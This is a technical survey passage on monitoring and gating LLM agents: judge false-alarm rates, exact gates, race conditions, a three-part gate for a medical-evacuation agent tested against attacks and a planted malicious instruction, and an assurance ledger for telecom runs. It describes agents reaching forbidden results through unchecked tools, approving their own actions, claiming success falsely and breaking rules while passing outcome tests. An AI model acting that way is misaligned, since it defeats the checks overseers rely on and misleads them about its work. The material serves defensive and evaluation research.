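Language models can judge requirements that have no formula, such as whether an answer was appropriate. Their reliability depends heavily on the model and the information it is given. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the outcome raised false alarms on 33% of faultless runs. A judge with 14 billion parameters that examined the steps raised none, but one with 8 billion parameters flagged every faultless run.

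When faults are uncommon, a 33% false alarm rate means most alarms are false. If 5% of runs are faulty and the judge catches all of them, only about one alarm in seven indicates a real fault.

Judges seem especially weak at noticing that an agent has claimed success without doing the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how well they ranked such runs above others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges scored at most 0.65 on customer-service runs and 0.54 on a second benchmark. In the customer-service runs, they appeared to rely on how confidently the agent ended the conversation. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored 0.83 and 0.95 and were 3,300 times faster. They had to learn from labelled examples, which a company may not have for a new requirement.

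Judges can also use more computation than the agent. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor with 27 billion parameters used at least four to eight times as much computation as the agent's own turn, and 41 to 64 times as much for agents that activate only part of their model for each word. A single call took 33 seconds when the monitor handled one call at a time, so checking every action in a 50-step run would add almost half an hour. A company can more easily use a judge to check a few high-risk actions, or a sample of completed runs, than use it to gate every action.

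### When a gate gives an exact guarantee

A gate based on a deterministic rule can rule out violations entirely, which is a stronger guarantee than an error rate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves when this is possible without refusing any action in a compliant run. Every violation must become definite at some point in the run, and the gate must be able to work out from the history whether an action would cause one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) shows that if a rule is so complicated that no program can always decide whether a call is allowed, any safe gate must refuse some permissible calls.

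The proof doesn't help if some actions bypass the gate. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined frameworks that pause an agent until a person approves an action. When the agent had started another action in the same step, that action went ahead during the pause, so rejecting the request couldn't prevent it. This happened in every framework tested that had such a gate. The guarantee holds only if every action the rule covers passes through the gate, including actions that run in parallel or that another agent carries out.

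The action must take effect in the same state that the gate checked. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of infrastructure changes on a PostgreSQL database, such as releasing a copy of a dataset that has passed validation. In some trials, another program changed the database just before the write, for instance by marking the validation as failed.

A separate check before the write led to unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, exactly as many as no check at all. The timing was deliberately unfavourable, so this isn't an estimate of how often it happens in practice. Checks that formed a single indivisible operation with the write led to none in 3,520 trials per method. Their usefulness differed a lot, though:

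| Check made together with the write | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Trials completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this database entry changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Does the safety condition still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

Checking the safety condition took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. This check works better because most changes don't matter, such as a new audit number on a dataset that is still valid. But when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the stated conditions, all five got past it. The guarantee holds exactly for the rule as written, but that rule may cover less than the hazard it came from.

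A gate's reliability also depends on where it gets its information. Some checks compared a database entry's current version number with the one the agent had seen. When the agent supplied the number it had seen, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote down the wrong number. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded that number.

### Why refusing actions can't make one happen

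Even a perfect gate can't enforce a duty to act, such as running a diagnostic after every repair. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) links this limit to older results in computer science. In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor which can only stop a program can enforce only prohibitions. In 2005, Ligatti and colleagues showed that monitors which can also suppress and insert actions can enforce more.

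Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate must allow or refuse the payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the agent produces the confirmation and then release both.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) blocks an agent's unsafe tool calls and advises it on what to do instead. In the paper's example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before it makes a booking. If it tries to book too early, MENTOR blocks the call and advises it to check the distance first. Without this advice, an agent can keep repeating the same blocked calls. The requested booking is an "open duty" until the booking system confirms it, and the agent can't end the task while a duty is open. MENTOR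 uses the formal rules to calculate in advance which tools are unsafe in each situation and which bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. If a model's word probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can also make the required call more likely while the model is writing.

This still doesn't guarantee the booking, since the agent can keep making other permitted calls and the airline's system may be down. If a required action is simple enough, ordinary software should perform it. For example, a hospital can have software alert a nurse when certain symptoms appear, whether or not the agent asks. For other duties, the company needs a deadline and a person who takes over if the agent misses it.

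### What the monitor should record

An alarm can stop harm today and still be useless as evidence next year. For event 4 in the payment example, a useful record would contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement and version | Payment approval rule, version 3 |
| Facts used | The agent proposed B at event 4, and the log contains no approval for B |
| Verdict | Violation if executed |
| Confidence | Exact, if the system logs every approval |
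| Intervention | Gate refused payment B and asked the account holder |
| Outcome | Account holder rejected B, and no payment took place |

The verdict also needs an "undecidable" option for cases where facts are missing. ProbGuard's warnings contain the rule, the current state, the move that made a violation likely and the probability of that violation. An auditor would also need the version of the learned model and a record of what the agent did next. The outcome often becomes known only later, so the system should add it as a separate entry that links to the verdict. A company needs these outcomes to tell how many of its alarms were right.

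The confidence field should not simply repeat a model's stated confidence. In the *trajectory-judge* study, the small judge that flagged every faultless run gave a confidence of 0.90 in 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues found that agents' confidence in their own proposals was near the maximum for 87% of them and barely distinguished safe proposals from unsafe ones. For a judge, the record should refer to error rates measured on labelled runs of the same kind.

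### Testing the monitor itself

If a monitor reports no violations in a month, either the agent complied or the monitor missed something. Checking a random sample of runs that passed won't show which if violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one of 1,000 runs and the monitor misses a fifth of violations. A reviewer who checks 500 passed runs would expect to find only 0.1 missed violations.

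Developers therefore need to insert known violations into test runs. If the monitor catches all of 60 independent violations, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 4.9%, using the same formula for zero failures in simulation. This bound applies only to violations like the inserted ones. To measure false alarms, developers need a separate set of harmless runs, including unusual ones that resemble violations.

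The company should keep measuring errors during operation and set limits for them, such as at most 2% false alarms over the last 1,000 checked verdicts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that basic temporal logic can't express such a rate because it can't count, so the company needs a more expressive monitoring language or a separate calculation.

The company also has to decide what happens when the monitor is unavailable. Refusing everything during an outage is sensible for payments, but a hospital's patients may get no answer to an urgent question unless a nurse takes over. Allowing everything leaves the rule unenforced. Suppose the phone agent had a perfect gate that was down 2% of the time and let every call through during outages. Based on the agent's violation rate in tests, we'd expect it still to break the rule about ended contracts in about 1.9%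 of the cases where the rule applies.

Neither the AgentSpec nor the ProbGuard experiments include a monitor outage. Developers can test one by switching off the monitor in simulation and checking whether the system refuses, allows or hands over the action as planned. In operation, the log should record when the monitor was down or too slow to answer. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether an hour with no recorded violations was actually monitored.

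## One specification checked in simulation and enforced at runtime

A gate's test results carry over to real use only if it applies the same rules to the same kind of events in both settings. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos and six co-authors, posted October 2026) uses one specification in simulation and at runtime. Its main example is an agent that helps military staff organise medical evacuations. The team assumes that the armed forces buy the model ready-made and can't retrain it, so the controls have to sit between the agent and the systems it acts on.

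### Three kinds of check on one stream of events

Trusted software outside the agent translates everything the agent plans, calls or reads into typed events. It uses these events to maintain a world model that tracks where each casualty's medical record is, which data channels are open, who has approved what, and where aircraft may fly and land. All checks use the same events and world model.

The team splits each policy clause into up to three parts. The spatial part covers where things are and where they could go. For this part, the team puts physical places and computer networks in one graph and measures the connections by distance or by the number of boundaries data would cross. The spatial checks include whether a protected record could travel through open channels to a network where it isn't allowed, and whether a landing zone is too close to a threat.

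The temporal part concerns what must have happened earlier, and how recently. Using $\mathbf{O}$ for "once" as before, but with a time limit $W$, the rule for sharing a record $r$ with a partner $X$ is roughly:

$$\mathrm{BringWithinReach}(r,X) \Rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{\le W}\,\mathrm{ApproveRelease}(r,X)$$

An approval for another casualty or another partner doesn't count. A second rule allows an urgent flight to launch only if the casualty report is at most an hour old.

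The semantic part reads text to identify protected records. It classifies a record as protected if it has an official marking, and as presumed protected if it has no marking but contains words from a fixed list. It also looks for summaries the agent made from a protected record that still identify the patient. This part runs first because the other two use its results to determine which records to protect.

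The team proves that no fixed temporal formula in MonPoly's logic can express "this record could reach that network" for networks of every size, although a single formula would be simpler. Engineers could list every path through a small network, but the list would be out of date as soon as the agent opened a new channel. If they know the maximum number of locations, they can write one long formula that stays correct when channels are added, so the case for splitting is partly practical. The team doesn't claim that three is the right number of parts.

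### Four verdicts and when a rule applies

Each part returns one of four verdicts, from best to worst: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, violated. The combined verdict is the worst of them:

$$v = \max(v_{\text{space}},\ v_{\text{time}},\ v_{\text{text}})$$

"Presumably" means that the verdict depends on a heuristic, here the word list, so a word match alone can't produce a definite violation. Under the default policy, the gate blocks definite violations and passes presumed ones to a person, while under the stricter policy it blocks both.

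Taking the worst verdict doesn't work for every rule. An aircraft may cross the front line, carry military materiel or fly under the medical emblem, but it may not do all three at once. If the spatial part reported a violation at every crossing, the gate would block lawful flights. The team therefore lets a part determine when a rule applies. The emblem rule counts as satisfied while the aircraft is on the friendly side of the line, and the other parts determine the verdict once it crosses.

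Adding such a condition can remove refusals but never create one. But if the condition is wrongly false, it hides a real violation. Each refusal lists the parts that detected the violation and the conditions that made the rule apply.

The scheme has no verdict for missing evidence, and its rules handle gaps inconsistently. If an approval is missing from the log, the temporal part reports a violation and the gate blocks a legitimate action. If a record has lost its marking and contains no listed word, the semantic part detects nothing to protect. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate value for the completeness of the evidence, so that a monitor that has lost contact with a robot reports "unknown" rather than "no violation".

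### Trying an action before committing it

Before the agent's action takes effect, the gate applies it to a copy of the world model, runs the checks on the result and rolls the copy back. It commits the action only if the blocking policy allows it. For example, if the agent tries to open a channel between two networks, a check on the action alone might find nothing wrong because no record has moved yet. But on the copy, the open channel means a protected record can reach a forbidden network, so the gate blocks the action.

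This is easy in a simulation because software can copy the simulated world. *Cordon* (2026) does something similar for real files and some configuration settings. The agent works in a separate view where it can see its own changes, and Cordon transfers them to the real workspace once they are approved. If a tool makes changes that Cordon can't undo, Cordon either blocks the tool or records that the agent has gone beyond what is recoverable. Even a perfect copy can go out of date between the trial and the real action, the problem Zheng and colleagues measured in databases.

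In the evacuation scenarios, the checks took an average of 5.2 microseconds per event on an Apple M4 Pro, not counting the model's response time or network delays. The simulated networks were small, and the spatial check takes longer on larger ones.

### Nine attacks and 400 variations

The team first wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences of tool calls for the evacuation agent:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate sequences with a refusal |
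|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one part | 78% | 0% |
| Spatial and temporal | 56% | 0% |
| Temporal and semantic | 44% | 0% |
| Spatial and semantic | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default policy | 11% | 0% |
| All three, stricter policy | 0% | 0% |
| Rules on single calls, without history | 67% | 33% |

The 78% figure makes the single parts look weaker than they are, because the other two parts rely on the semantic part to identify which records to protect. When the team supplied that information separately, the spatial part alone caught four of the nine attacks, and the spatial and temporal parts together caught six. The semantic part was still necessary, because no label supplied in advance can cover a summary that the agent writes during the run.

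The 11% under the default policy is one attack, which the gate referred to a person instead of refusing. This counts as a success for the attacker, although the person might have stopped the attack.

The last row is the team's own version of a rule system like AgentSpec. They didn't compare their gate with a single rule engine that remembers earlier events, so the results don't show that splitting rules into three parts works better than such an engine.

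Nine attacks are too few to establish a low failure rate, because even when none succeeds, the 95% interval reaches 29.9%. The team repeated the test on an agent that plans military supply convoys and got the same percentages, but they had written those attacks as counterparts of the first nine, so the result adds almost nothing to the evidence on failure rates. It does show that the method is easy to adapt, since the new domain took only about 40 lines of new content.

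The next test used 400 scenarios per domain, generated from seven patterns that varied details such as distances, approval times, open channels and the position of the harmful step. The full gate missed no attacks and refused no legitimate sequences. The upper limits are 1.8% for missed attacks and 2.0% for wrong refusals, which implies that roughly 210 of the 400 scenarios were attacks. The best pair of the gate's parts missed 27.7% of attacks.

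The 1.8% limit applies only to further variations on these seven patterns, not to attacks the team hadn't thought of. The team acknowledges that the semantic check is especially vulnerable because an attacker can avoid the words on its list.

The team's code for detecting temporal violations agreed with MonPoly, an independent program, on the evacuation sequences. Both found violations at the same six of 32 points. But no hand-written attack omitted a flight clearance or launch approval, so the comparison doesn't show whether both programs would detect such an omission. The spatial and semantic parts of the implementation have not been compared with other software.

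Kekatos and colleagues ran a simpler monitor on other researchers' logs, and it raised frequent false alarms. In 136 of the 483 STAC attacks, the last step was a kind of action that none of the monitor's five rules covered. This monitor differs too much from the three-part gate for these results to estimate the gate's performance, but they show why a clean result on the team's own scenarios is weak evidence about other people's scenarios.

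### What the agent does after a refusal

Fixed sequences can't show whether an agent finds a permitted alternative after a refusal. For this, the team wrote a simple planner that has to get an urgent casualty's record to a medical facility. It tries the fastest facility first and doesn't know the rules on releasing records. If the gate refuses for a spatial reason, it tries the next facility, and if the reason is temporal, it asks for the missing approval. The team ran 400 simulated episodes with and without the gate:

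| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Episodes with a delivery | 100% | 85% |
| Episodes with a delivery and no violation | 23% | 85% |

The upper limit on violations with the gate is 1.0%. The last row follows from the other two and is the fairest measure of usefulness if a delivery that breaks the rules doesn't count as a success.

The gate refused at least one action in 308 episodes. The planner still made a permitted delivery in 248 of them. In the other 60, it could not reach a permitted facility and stopped without delivering. A typical episode needed two extra tool calls and one more round of planning. The 15-point drop in deliveries therefore came from following the rules, not from mistakes by the gate.

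But a missing record may matter more to a casualty than a rule about sharing it. The specification can't express a duty such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", because all its rules concern the past or present. A real service would need a person to take over the 60 abandoned cases.

The planner was also written to interpret refusals. The team tested a language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, in only 12 episodes per condition. With a malicious instruction planted in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in six episodes without the gate and in none with it. Without the planted instruction, it reached one in a single episode without the gate and in none with it. The interval for zero in 12 extends to 24.2%, so the test mainly shows that the gate works on tool calls from a real model.

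It also shows a drawback that the fixed sequences did not reveal. The gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode without a planted instruction, compared with 2.4 per episode with one. The model could work around these refusals, but most of the inconvenience occurred in episodes without an attack.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also uses one set of temporal rules to score finished runs and to check calls before execution, and it tests how seven models respond to those checks, with 360 runs per model and setting. Blocking a call with a warning made five of the models follow the rules better, while two strong models did slightly worse. A harsher setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst option for four models because it left them no chance to recover. The tasks were artificial, with tools that did simple arithmetic, and the milder setting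 let a blocked call through if the model repeated it. Still, these results suggest that the 80% recovery rate of a purpose-built planner may not carry over to other agents.

### Defects in the rules and around the gate

The generated scenarios exposed a mistake in the specification that the hand-written ones had missed. A record can be shared with a partner by sending it directly or by opening a channel to the partner's network. The gate looked up the approval for a direct release under the partner's name, but for a channel it looked under the type of network, where nobody had filed an approval.

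The hand-written attack contained no approval, so the gate refused it and seemed to be working. The generator also produced 33 legitimate cases in which someone had approved the release before the agent opened the channel, and the gate refused them all. After the team made both lookups use the same key, the gate accepted these cases and the earlier results stayed the same.

This is a good argument for connecting the specification to a scenario generator and including cases that the gate should allow. However, the same team built the generator, and it could only vary what they had included. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for the instruction documents that agents use as skills, shows what outside material can add. In tests on 152 labelled runs and 216 runs of published skills, it found 34 confirmed violations, including one caused by a defect, acknowledged by the maintainer, in an NVIDIA specification.

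Two further problems lay outside the rules. First, several tools could have the same effect, but only some went through the relevant check, so an agent could reach a forbidden result without breaking any rule the gate applied. Second, the agent had access to the tools for granting approvals, so it could approve its own actions.

The team found both problems only after completing the rest of the evaluation, then repeated all the measurements with a corrected gate. They had found the unchecked tools through an audit, a deliberate change in the order of steps, and a live run in which the agent happened upon the gap. To find such gaps systematically, they added a coverage test. For every tool that can produce a restricted effect, the test tries to produce a forbidden one and requires the gate to refuse. The event record now includes who issued each approval, and the gate accepts only approvals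 from someone other than the agent.

The coverage test needs a complete list of tools and their effects. *Metis* (2026) calls for gates to report which paths to an effect they actually check, and *guardscope* (2026) measures this independently. It runs a fixed set of tasks and compares the gate's decisions with the operating system kernel's records to find actions that never reached the gate. This can reveal a path missing from the list if the test tasks use it.

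Recording who issued an approval prevents the agent from approving its own actions, but doesn't ensure that the approval is sound. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026) checks that an approval exists and uses it up. *Agenra* states that the monitor can't check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

### Which connections exist

The study connects more parts of the assurance stack than most work on agents, but the chain stops before the audit:

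| Connection | What the team built | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to specification | Clauses split by hand into three parts | An independent review of the split |
| Specification to simulation | Designed and generated scenarios | Scenarios written by others |
| Simulation to gate | The same gate for scripted planners and a language model | Use outside the simulator |
| Gate to audit record | Refusals that name the parts and conditions behind them | An outside auditor who has tried to use them |
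| Record to claim | Nothing | An assurance case |
| Operation to requirements | Nothing | Field evidence and a way to act on it |

The third row needs the most care because the team ran the gate "live" only in the sense that it checked actions as an agent proposed them. The world was still simulated, and the gate read the same world model that determined whether a violation had occurred. Its record was therefore always true, so the phone company's problem, where a contract has ended but the database doesn't show it, couldn't arise. A deployed gate would have to build its world model from reports that may be late or wrong, and we can't tell from the zero violations how often that would matter.

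The single specification's temporal formulas have two implementations. MonPoly checked them on stored sequences, but inside the loop the team used its own code for all three parts of the specification. The two implementations gave the same results on the sequences the team compared, but someone would have to repeat that comparison whenever either changed.

The paper argues that its refusals suit the record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, but no auditor has tested this. Alongside their certificate, Tuan and Sanyal propose a monitor that checks live events against safety properties. They tested neither the monitor nor the certificate.

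An assurance case for the evacuation agent could start from the three conditions in the paper's conclusion: the rules are right, every consequential action passes through the gate, and the record correctly shows who issued each approval. The evidence for them is uneven so far. The team's own scenarios support the first, a coverage test over known tools supports the second, and the third depends largely on trust in the software that writes the events.

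## Combining evidence of different strengths

Nobody can average the evidence about the evacuation agent into one level of assurance, because its parts describe different things. The same problem arises with a single rule. A phone company might have four results about the rule against restoring a line after a record has shown an ended contract (the 1% is invented):

| Kind of evidence | Result | What it describes |
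|---|---|---|
| Test count | The agent broke the rule in 30 of the 32 test runs where it applied | Those runs |
| Risk bound | With 95% confidence, the agent breaks the rule in at most 1% of calls | Calls from a stated population |
| Monitor's recall | The monitor catches 22 of 30 violations | The monitor |
| Gate's guarantee | No restoration that breaks the rule gets past the gate | The agent with the gate |

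The company can't work out how often its agent breaks the rule from a recall of 73% alone. If there are 1,000 violations a month, the monitor misses about 270, and if there are ten, it misses about three. The test count is evidence about next month's calls only if someone can argue that those calls resemble the tests.

### How the assurance ledger works

Xiaowei Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, designed the assurance ledger to keep such results apart and to specify when they can be combined. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, he attaches an acceptance contract to each requirement, which fixes what evidence would be enough. An exact contract demands that the rule hold in every run of the deployment, under stated assumptions. A test-suite contract demands that the rule apply at least $k$ times in a named suite and that the agent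 never break it. A risk contract sets a limit for a named distribution of runs:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\delta$$

The limit and the confidence in it are separate quantities, and Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider this distinction necessary for assessing risk properly. For example, the 3,000 clean runs support a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a limit of 0.05% with only 78% confidence.

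*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes similar contracts for software that agents write. For the requirement that users can read only their own documents, its example lists four guarantees, including that the system rejects expired login tokens and never returns a deleted document. The contract also names the techniques and thresholds that would support each guarantee. An agent may draft the contract, but a person has to approve it.

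Each result enters Huang's ledger as an evidence record with eight fields, here filled in for the test count:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Deployment | The telecom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the default policy and GPT-4.1 as the customer |
| Target | No restoration after a record has shown an ended contract |
| What the checker can read | The complete log |
| Type of claim | Test suite |
| Value | Applied in 32 runs, broken in 30 |
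| Suite or distribution | 456 released benchmark runs |
| Assumptions | The rule is read correctly and the checker implements that reading |
| Lineage | Rule extracted from the policy and audited by people |

A claim can also be exact, an upper or lower bound on risk, or merely descriptive, like a monitor's recall. Every available method has a record with the same fields but no value, so a reader can tell a check that nobody has run from one that ran and found nothing.

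A requirement is addressed if at least one available method could decide it, and established if actual results meet its contract. If a requirement is addressed but not established, the ledger records the reason, such as an observed violation, too few runs in which the rule applied, or an unresolved assumption. Software can assign these statuses by following a fixed list of permitted inferences, but people still have to decide whether the assumptions are true.

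### Why evidence stays with its deployment

The permitted inferences all assume that the deployment stays the same. Suppose the phone company adds a gate for ended contracts and wants to keep its old test results for the other rules. With the gate, the agent receives refusals it never saw in those tests. It might respond by trying another tool, giving the customer a false explanation or, like two of the models Elkoussy and Perez tested, following the rules slightly less well.

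The company can rerun the tests or argue that the old results still apply. One simple argument is that the gate changes nothing until its first refusal. If the agent broke another rule in at most 2% of calls without the gate, and the gate would refuse something in at most 1% of calls, then the agent with the gate breaks that rule in at most 3% of calls. This assumes that the gate doesn't affect the agent in any other way, such as through a change to its prompt.

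*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that evidence from one group of users or one period may not carry over to another. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes that a human approval of an agent's work should similarly cover only the versions of the rules, components, inputs and outputs in the evidence that the reviewer saw.

### The missing compliance term

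Most benchmarks test whether the agent reached the right outcome, so companies often have much more evidence about outcomes than about compliance. Let $F$ be the event that a run fails the outcome test, $V$ the event that it breaks a rule, and $B$ the event that it breaks a rule but passes the outcome test. Every run that breaks a rule either fails the outcome test or passes it. If evidence shows that $\Pr(F) \le u$ and $\Pr(B) \le b$, then

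$$\Pr(V) = \Pr(V \cap F) + \Pr(B) \le \Pr(F) + \Pr(B) \le u + b$$

Suppose we are 97.5% confident that the phone agent fails the outcome test in at most 4% of calls, and 97.5% confident that it passes the test but breaks a rule in at most 1%. We can then be at least 95% confident that it breaks a rule in at most 5% of calls, because the two bounds' chances of being wrong add up to at most 5%.

If the company knows only the 4% outcome failure rate, the rate of rule violations could still be as high as 100%. An agent that restored every suspended line on request might satisfy every customer and pass every outcome test while breaking the rule in every call. Reducing outcome failures to 0.1% would not change this, and neither would a monitor that predicted them perfectly.

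Huang concludes that someone has to measure $B$ or rule it out. A company can rule it out for a particular rule by adding that rule to the outcome test. To measure it, the company has to check runs that passed. But if it can check a random sample of all runs against the rule, it can estimate $\Pr(V)$ directly, without $u$. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what an outcome score leaves out than for calculating the best possible bound.

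Of the 456 telecom runs, 231 failed the outcome test and another 160 passed it but broke a rule, so $u + b$ corresponds to 391 runs, or 86%. Only 338 runs (74%) broke a rule. The sum is higher because it includes 53 runs that failed the outcome test without breaking any rule.

Other agents also have a large missing term. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. They used a model judge to check each run for policy violations, false statements about policies or data, claims that didn't match the agent's actions, ignored wishes and unanswered questions. They call a run a corrupt success if it passes the outcome test but fails at least one of these checks.

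| Agent and domain | Passed the outcome test | Also passed every check | Corrupt successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 18% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 52% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 31% |

In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on outcomes alone but lower when the other checks were included. The outcome score therefore gave the wrong ranking of how often the two models completed a task properly.

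These shares depend on the judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under test. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model. They didn't report a similar review of the runs the judge cleared, so the true shares could be higher. The checks also treat a small misstatement and a forbidden refund as equally disqualifying.

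A corrupt success is different from a false success, in which the agent claims to have completed a task it failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* notes that no run can be both. Even a perfect detector of false successes therefore provides no information about the size of $B$.

### Adding up several requirements

A deployment has to follow many rules, and the chance of breaking at least one is at most the sum of the separate limits:

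$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_m$$

This holds with confidence at least $1 - (\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_m)$, whether or not the violations tend to occur together. All the limits must apply to the same deployment and the same distribution of runs.

Adding the limits for separate rules gives a weak result when there are many rules. Suppose 3,000 independent runs contain no violation of any of 20 rules. Each rule's violation rate has an upper limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence. The limits add up to 2%, but the guaranteed confidence falls to zero because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, and 20 such chances add up to 100%. The company should instead treat "broke at least one of the 20 rules" as a single event. That event also never occurred in the 3,000 runs, so its limit is 0.1% with 95% confidence. Adding limits makes sense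 when the evidence for different rules comes from different samples.

Only upper bounds belong in the sum. A rule with an exact guarantee adds zero if its assumptions hold and the other bounds also apply to the deployment with the gate. A test suite with no failures can't be counted as zero, because it doesn't give an upper bound for real calls without a further argument. The lower bounds from the rare-event method of Wang and colleagues can't be included either.

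### Four checks on 456 telecom runs

Huang tested the ledger on the telecom runs by adding one check at a time. The outcome test covers the final state and whether the agent took certain required actions. The rule checker compares the complete log with 19 rules, leaving out a formatting rule that the agent broke in 452 runs.

The support check covers two kinds of decision. If the agent says a fault is fixed, it must have run a successful diagnostic after its last change, and if it sells extra data, it must have seen that the allowance was used up. The monitor is a simple classifier trained on the outcome test's results to predict which runs would fail.

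| Check added | Runs it flags | Total flagged so far | Runs that no other check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

The support check adds only ten runs to the total, but it found no supporting diagnostic for 123 of the agent's 181 closing claims that a fault was fixed. The outcome test passed 71 of the 117 runs that the support check flagged.

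The total of 407 includes six runs that only the monitor flagged, so it isn't a count of proven failures. All six passed the outcome test, whose result the monitor was meant to predict. They are false alarms by that measure, though a person reading them might find some other fault.

The checker found 540 rule violations, counting each rule at most once per run. Of these, 307 concern four rules whose conditions depend on which fault the testers had inserted. Only the checker had this information, so the agent may have lacked the information to determine that a particular check was needed.

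The monitor and the outcome test both flagged 161 runs as failed, while two independent checks with the same flag rates would both have flagged about 93. The monitor had learned from the outcome test's labels, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. If the outcome test wrongly passes a certain kind of run, the monitor learns to pass it too. Huang therefore counts two sources that share labels as one piece of evidence. By contrast, the rule checker and the outcome test both flagged 178 runs, close to the 171 expected by chance, so a run's outcome is a poor guide to whether the agent followed the rules.

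### One rule with two ledger entries

The outcome test passed 22 of the 30 runs that broke the rule about ended contracts, because it can require an action but can't forbid one. The monitor flagged none of the 30, not even the eight that failed the outcome test.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a method of building assurance cases, recommends weighing evidence by comparing how likely it is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The monitor stayed silent in all 30 runs where the agent broke this rule and in 57% of the other 426. Silence on these runs is therefore weak evidence of a violation. A reviewer who opened only the runs with alarms would have seen no violations of this rule.

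When Huang trained the monitor on violations of this rule instead, it caught 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. He repeated the comparison on runs with GPT-4.1 as the agent, which broke the rule 22 times. The monitor trained on outcomes caught none of these violations, and the one trained on the rule caught 20.

He then replayed the recorded restorations through a gate, which refused all 30 that broke the rule. The ledger now has two entries for the same rule:

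| | Agent without the gate | Agent with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Test suite | Exact |
| Evidence | 30 violations in 32 applicable runs | The gate executes only restorations that the rule allows |
| Status | Addressed, not established | Established under assumptions |
| Assumptions | The rule is read and checked correctly | Every restoration goes through the gate, which remembers earlier records and checks the state that exists at execution |
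| The other 19 rules | Seven established on the suite, twelve not | No evidence yet |

The exact guarantee comes from how the gate works. The 30 refusals only test whether the software behaves as designed. The gate provides little evidence about the rest of the policy, as the last row shows. Even the seven rules with no violations in the original tests need to be tested again, because nobody has run the agent with the gate.

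### Limits of the telecom evaluation

The agent's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025, so its violation rates are weak evidence about current agents. The way the ledger classifies evidence doesn't depend on the model's age, but the checks might find fewer violations with a better agent.

Huang used simple stand-ins for several of the methods that the ledger is meant to combine, so the results don't show how accurate the full methods are. A model, rather than people, audited the two conditions in the support check. Huang co-wrote the papers on five of the methods he built the ledger around. He also describes how six other families of methods would fit, but he didn't run any of them. He finds that two of the six, which compare several runs, need an extension of his logic.

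The 20 rules are one interpretation of one company policy. The test-suite contracts only required each rule to apply at least once ($k = 1$), a very weak requirement, but the seven rules that met their contracts each applied in at least 83 runs. The replay stopped at each refusal, so it doesn't show whether the agent would then have helped the customer in some permitted way or broken another rule.

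None of the four checks flagged the remaining 49 runs. This doesn't prove that the agent complied, because the checks would miss some failures, such as a polite but false explanation of a charge. To find such failures, someone would have to read the runs without relying on the checks. The ledger also lists the probability of breaking any of the rules in real use as unaddressed, because no method in the evaluation could put an upper bound on it.

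### Older work on combining evidence

Safety engineers have long hoped that two different arguments for the same claim would protect each other, like two brakes on a car. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, tested this idea in a mathematical model of a safety system. One argument rests on tests without a failure and the other on a proof that the software meets its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second argument reduced the doubt to a third of what it had been. With other starting beliefs, adding a successful proof made things worse. The claim here is that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands:

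| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

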